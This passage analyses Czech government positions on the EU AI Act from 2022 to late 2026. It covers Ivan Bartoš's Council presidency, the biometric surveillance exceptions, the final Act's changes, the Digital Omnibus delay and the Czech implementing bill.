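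The demand for impact assessments is harder to dismiss. The Council's text required a system's maker to consider risks to fundamental rights, but the maker may not know how an authority will use the product. The same software could help one welfare office find people missing out on benefits and help another decide whose payments to stop. Existing law sometimes required users to assess the effects on data protection, but that is narrower than assessing the effects on all fundamental rights.

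The letter also explained why the definition of AI mattered for rights. Its example was SyRI, a Dutch government system that created risk profiles of people with what the letter described as a spreadsheet and a script. The Council's narrower definition would leave out such simple rule-based systems, however much harm they did. The signatories feared that this would also reward using older software over more advanced techniques. But other laws can still apply to such systems, as when a Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020 on human rights grounds.

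Neither Bartoš nor his office is known to have replied publicly to the letter, though he may have answered privately. On 20 December the Czech government's newsletter said that the law would require AI makers to respect human rights and would "completely" ban social scoring, but it did not mention the exemptions for police and national security. The dispute continued after the Czech presidency, and in July 2023 Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (2023) still called for limits on surveillance by national security, police and migration authorities.

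### The Pirate politician as chairman

The police exceptions fit poorly with Bartoš's record on privacy. He had attacked the EU plan to scan everyone's private messages. Live facial recognition raises a similar objection, since the police scan every passer-by to find a few people. Yet he did not object to the wider exceptions in any of his recorded remarks from 2022.

He described the message plan as an obligation to search "all" private communication, whereas the AI Act required no government to use facial recognition, and police needed approval for each use. Someone could consistently reject the message plan and tolerate the AI Act's rules on facial recognition, but Bartoš is not on record as making that argument.

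Two of Bartoš's party colleagues commented on him in a Politico profile, but their comments do not settle the matter because neither discusses biometric surveillance. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate in the European Parliament, said before the presidency that Bartoš "really pushes for the values he believes in". Markéta Gregorová, another Pirate member, called him accommodating and persuasive.

The best defence of Bartoš is that he was chairing negotiations among 27 governments and could not write his own party's policy into their text. Some of those governments had asked for the clearer national security exemption, and he would have risked the whole agreement by resisting it on the Pirates' behalf. His party's weak position in the Czech coalition also limited him at home.

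This defence is convincing for the national security exclusion but weaker for the travel document checks, because he reportedly wanted that exemption himself. It also does not explain why he promised "full" respect for fundamental rights. As chairman he had good reason to praise the agreement, but he could have done so without claiming that much.

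## Czech positions from the final negotiations to the present

Bartoš kept the digital portfolio until 30 September 2024, so he was in office during the trilogues of 2023, the final votes of spring 2024 and the AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024. The Czech positions of 2022 and the next two years therefore came mostly from the same office. After Czechia's Council presidency ended, Sweden, Spain and Belgium held the presidency in turn. Bartoš could now speak for his own government alone, but he hardly did so in public on the hardest questions about AI.

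### The trilogues of 2023

According to the Czech government's newsletter of 16 November 2023, the fourth political trilogue, on 24 October, made little progress towards a deal. The negotiators agreed only on Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk. They kept a filter that let providers exclude some listed systems, despite a critical legal opinion from the Parliament, and classed profiling as always high-risk. More than ten important topics remained open, including the Annex III list, the bans and the rules for foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4).

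The newsletter gives no Czech position on any of these topics. Czechia had an obvious reason to support the filter, since its presidency had written an earlier version of it, but the newsletter presents the agreement as news from Brussels.

Foundation models caused the sharpest dispute. Spain, which held the presidency, proposed tiers of obligations, with the strictest for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy opposed this, and national officials were to meet again on 23 November to break the deadlock, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. France wanted "regulated self-regulation", which Germany and Italy supported in a joint paper, while other countries were more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Jakub Mareček, in an article for AIC FEL ČVUT, the AI centre at the Czech Technical University in Prague, linked the French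 and German resistance to the domestic companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Mistral eventually supported the regulation.

Czechia is not known to have taken a side in public, and its preference is hard to infer from its 2022 text. By postponing the rules for general-purpose AI, the Czechs had spared model developers immediate obligations, as France now wanted to do. But they had also planned for binding requirements to follow, which self-regulation would have avoided. Czech diplomats may well have argued for one side in the Council's working party, where discussions are confidential.

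The closest thing to a public position came from D9+, a group of digitally advanced EU states whose ministers met in Brussels on 4 December. The Czech government's newsletter of 10 January 2024 reports that they stressed balanced regulation and innovation, predictable rules and responsible use of AI. These aims were general enough that either camp in the dispute could have agreed to them.

Bartoš led the Czech delegation at the ministers' meeting the next day, which included a short discussion of the AI Act. The newsletter quotes his remarks on infrastructure rather than the Act. He said that Europe had to invest in infrastructure to benefit from AI, cloud computing and quantum technology, and that public money should help where the market failed, especially with fast internet in rural areas. The final trilogue opened on 6 December and produced a political agreement on 8 December, after 36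 hours of negotiation.

Czechia's vote is better evidence of its position than its public statements. On 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all the member states backed the agreement, according to the Czech government's newsletter of 22 February. Czechia therefore accepted the rules on classification, biometrics and general-purpose AI, whatever it had argued for earlier. In the newsletter, the government welcomed the Act as a source of legal certainty that would make AI services easier to develop, run and sell across the EU. It also advertised a podcast in which two diplomats explained how the negotiators had balanced innovation with safety. This kept the earlier idea of a balance but replaced fundamental rights with safety.

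### How the final Act differs from the 2022 text

The 2022 text left it to the Commission to explain when a listed system's output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Article 6(3) of the final Act answers much of the question itself. A listed system can avoid the high-risk requirements if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
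- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Czech text had said something similar only in its recitals, and said it would typically be the case, not always. A provider that considers its system exempt must also document why and register the system in the EU database.

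The outcome is much the same for the two recruitment tools discussed earlier. The formatting tool can probably still avoid the requirements, because putting applications into a common layout is a narrow procedural task. The ranking tool cannot, because it profiles candidates. A tool that highlights relevant passages in an application is still a difficult case. Its maker could call this preparation, but the tool is probably profiling if it chooses passages by assessing the candidate's suitability. Of the three changes, this one preserves the most of the Czech presidency's work, because it keeps the idea and makes it easier to apply.

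The rules on general-purpose AI changed far more. As AIC FEL ČVUT pointed out, the December 2023 agreement contained specific rules where the Czech presidency's proposal had none. All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to the firms that build on their models, with some relief for open-source models.

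Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. If the Czech solution had become law on the same day as the final Act, the Commission would have had until February 2026 just to write the requirements. The duty to inform other firms, which the Czech text already included, also became more useful to small developers such as the maker of the ranking tool, who can now expect documentation of the underlying model. Direct regulation therefore placed some burden on model developers but helped the startups that depended on them.

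The final Act reversed most of the Council's wider exceptions for live facial recognition. Police may use it against a threat to life or physical safety only if the threat is "imminent", a word the Council had deleted. Threats to health and critical infrastructure no longer appear in the exception. For suspects, the Act lists 16 kinds of offence, such as murder and terrorism, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The Council had allowed more than twice as many kinds of offence. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system and, in urgent cases, request approval within 24 hours.

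The final Act also bans several practices that the 2022 text had permitted. It prohibits building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits using AI to read emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Other bans cover predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and biometric categorisation that infers characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation. The Parliament had demanded most of these bans in its position of June 2023.

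Some civil society demands that the ministers had left out in 2022 also partly succeeded. Public bodies and private firms that provide public services must assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with AI. Police and migration authorities must register their systems, though in a section of the database that the public cannot see.

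The Council kept some of its positions. The Act still excludes systems used exclusively for national security, and it explicitly leaves travel document verification off the high-risk list, as Bartoš had reportedly wanted. Life and health insurance pricing stayed on the list.

### Bartoš in March and August 2024

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. In a Digitální Česko press release the next day, *Europoslanci schválili nová pravidla pro umělou inteligenci* (2024), Bartoš said that keeping up with fast-moving technology meant being aware of both its opportunities and its risks. He credited the Czech presidency with winning the member states' unanimous support for the Act and said Czechia had played an important role in the later talks with the Parliament.

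The first claim is fair, at least for the Council's 2022 position. The second is harder to check. Spain led the decisive trilogues and Belgium finished the text, and the Czech newsletters on their work mention no particular Czech contribution. Bartoš may have meant that the Czech compromise gave the Council its starting point. That is true, but the negotiators then abandoned important parts of the compromise.

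The press release also promotes the bans on emotion recognition at work and on using AI to predict crimes. The civil society letter of October 2022 had requested both protections without success, and his office was now presenting them as benefits of the Act. The office also overstated the second ban, since police can still use AI to assess the risk of crime if the assessment is not based solely on profiling.

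Bartoš commented again on 1 August, when the Act entered into force. The Czech news agency CTK reported his comments from a press release, and its English version is a machine translation, so its exact wording deserves little weight. He again stressed the presidency's contribution and said he wanted to protect citizens' fundamental rights and "enable our businesses to become leaders in the industry". He said Europe was the first to address AI comprehensively and was setting a global standard, and that citizens could be assured that AI worked in their favour.

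He also said that sandboxes would reduce firms' initial costs and make them more competitive, and that several member states could set one up together. He could not have promised this as firmly in 2022, because the Council's text let national authorities decide whether to set one up, while the final Act obliges every member state to have a sandbox or take part in a joint one.

Startups would also be able to train models on European supercomputers. In CTK's account, this seems to be part of the AI Act, but it comes from a separate package that the Commission published in January 2024. The March press release had explained the relationship correctly. Access to the supercomputers benefited startups, but it is not evidence of how well the Act itself balances innovation and rights.

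According to CTK, Bartoš also argued that the Act was "not regulation in the traditional sense", because it focused on protecting people from misuse and high-risk systems. That is an odd description of a law with bans and heavy fines, but he probably meant that it regulates particular uses in proportion to their risk and leaves most AI alone.

Compared with 2022, Bartoš was more specific about innovation and more ambitious for Czech companies. He also no longer described the two aims as a delicate balance. In August 2024 he listed ethical use, rights and business leadership together, as if one law could achieve all three with little conflict between them. That was closer to his June 2022 podcast interview than to his statement that December. He still said nothing about police and biometric surveillance, even though the final Act gave him more favourable things to say about it.

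### The request for a delay

Prime Minister Petr Fiala dismissed Bartoš over the troubled digitalisation of building permits, which was unrelated to AI, and the Pirates left the government. The industry ministry, under Lukáš Vlček, then took the lead on applying the Act. On 28 May 2025 the government approved an implementation plan, described in *The government approved a key document for the development and safety* (2025) by the standards and metrology office (ÚNMZ). Under the plan, the Czech Telecommunication Office would supervise the market, the Czech Standards Agency would run the sandbox, and ÚNMZ would approve the organisations that certify high-risk systems.

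Nine days later, Czechia asked the EU to postpone part of the law by two years. Jan Kavalírek, then the government's AI commissioner, submitted the proposal to the Council on 6 June and gradually won over other member states, according to Sedlák's *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*. Kavalírek argued that firms risked fines for failing to meet requirements when the infrastructure for meeting them did not yet exist.

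A supporter of the Act can make this argument, since a firm cannot easily prove compliance without technical standards or certifiers. But a delay makes the people the law protects wait longer for checks on the systems that affect their jobs or benefits. Kavalírek called the eventual postponement a victory for European competitiveness.

Vlček's ministry meanwhile drafted a Czech law to accompany the Act. An EU regulation applies directly, so the bill could not relax the Act's requirements. It had to appoint the supervisors and set out procedures and penalties, and Vlček wanted it to do as little else as possible. *AI Act v ČR*, an undated leaflet from the telecommunication office (ČTÚ), promises "absolutely no gold plating", meaning no national requirements added to EU rules. ČTÚ describes its staff as guides rather than enforcers. Yet the leaflet's subtitle promises a fair playing field for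 innovation and the protection of citizens, which is very close to Bartoš's formula, and the leaflet argues that a product complying with the Act will earn customers' trust.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a wider package to simplify EU law, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026.

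It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These delays of 16 and 12 months are shorter than the Czechs had asked for. Sedlák gives Czechia much of the credit, but the only person he quotes is Kavalírek, who had an interest in claiming it. Czechia clearly pushed early for a delay, but it is uncertain how much this influenced the Commission.

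The Omnibus did not suspend the whole Act. The original bans and the duties for general-purpose models already applied when the Commission made its proposal (Council of the European Union's copy of the proposal). Transparency duties followed on 2 August 2026, as Dolejš (2026) explained to Czech firms in *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze*. The amendment eased some duties and extended support for smaller companies, according to epravo.cz's *AI omnibus*. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned AI apps that "undress" people in photographs, a change e15 reported in *Brusel přitvrdil vůči umělé inteligenci. Definitivně zakázal populární svlékací aplikace*.

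Andrej Babiš had replaced Fiala as prime minister in December 2025, and his government supported most of the Omnibus, including the delay. But it opposed one simplification, the Commission's plan to drop registration for listed systems that providers had themselves judged not to be high-risk. The government considered this open to abuse and preferred to simplify registration for everyone. The Czech Senate endorsed that position in its *Resolution of the Senate* (2026) and also warned that vague wording could weaken firms' duty to make sure their staff understand the AI they use.

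The objection matters because registration is the main outside check on the exemption that grew out of the Czech "purely accessory" test. Without registration, the maker of the highlighting tool could decide that its product was exempt, and the authorities might never learn about it. The 2022 Czech text had lacked this safeguard, which the government was now defending despite its limited enthusiasm for regulation.

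### The Babiš government and the Czech bill

Babiš's AI commissioner, Lukáš Kačena, mostly treats the Act as a matter of industrial policy. His presentation of 23 March 2026, *AI jako priorita vlády* (Kačena, 2026), listed a "non-bureaucratic" framework for the Act and the sandbox under support for domestic AI companies. His other plans included easier visas for AI specialists and vouchers for pilot projects. The slides do not mention fundamental rights. He told Czech Television that he feared Czechia would become an open-air museum, dependent on the United States or China, and that regulation should adapt flexibly to the technology (Podlešák, *Obávám se závislosti na USA nebo Číně, říká zmocněnec pro AI Kačena*). He also wants public offices to share AI tools instead of each developing its own (Domácí Politika, *Kačena chce úřadům dát společné nástroje pro umělou inteligenci*, 2026).

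ODS, the main opposition party from Fiala's old coalition, largely agrees on regulation. In a resolution of 29 April, its shadow cabinet demanded that Czechia apply the Act in a minimal form and prioritise using AI over regulating it (ODS, 2026).

On 9 November 2026 the government approved the implementing bill that Vlček's ministry had begun. It still had to go to the Chamber of Deputies, according to Brejlová's *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*, and was not yet law in early December. The telecommunication office, which had opened an AI department in September to prepare, would be the main supervisor, with the central bank and the data protection office responsible for certain areas.

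Czechia is late in appointing its supervisors. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and the industry ministry warned that the Commission could open infringement proceedings, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). The report gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, but that was the date before the Omnibus. The bill would cost more than 207 million crowns (roughly €8.5 million) from 2026 to 2028. The data protection office disputes its role and expects to receive too little money for the work. This is worrying for the protection of rights under the law, since the office has the most experience of privacy cases among the supervisors.

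MPO (2026), the industry ministry, explained that under the bill the supervisor could first ask a firm to correct a breach and would not open proceedings if it did. This leniency suits a startup that has misunderstood a documentation requirement better than a company that has knowingly used a banned practice. The ministry's summary does not mention live facial recognition, which Czech police could use only if a national law allowed it. On the same day, the government created an AI council chaired by the prime minister, with members from universities and business. On 1 December, MPO still listed the sandbox, which Bartoš had promoted more than two years earlier, as in preparation.

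Bartoš is not known to have commented publicly on AI regulation in 2025 or 2026, including on the delay, the Omnibus or the Czech bill. He remains a member of the Chamber of Deputies, where he questioned Babiš about affordable housing on 2 July 2026 (Bartoš, 2026, *Bartoš (Piráti): Paní ministryně má sama máslo na hlavě*). If the Czech bill reaches a vote there, he will have to take a position on how Czechia applies the AI Act, which he helped to negotiate.
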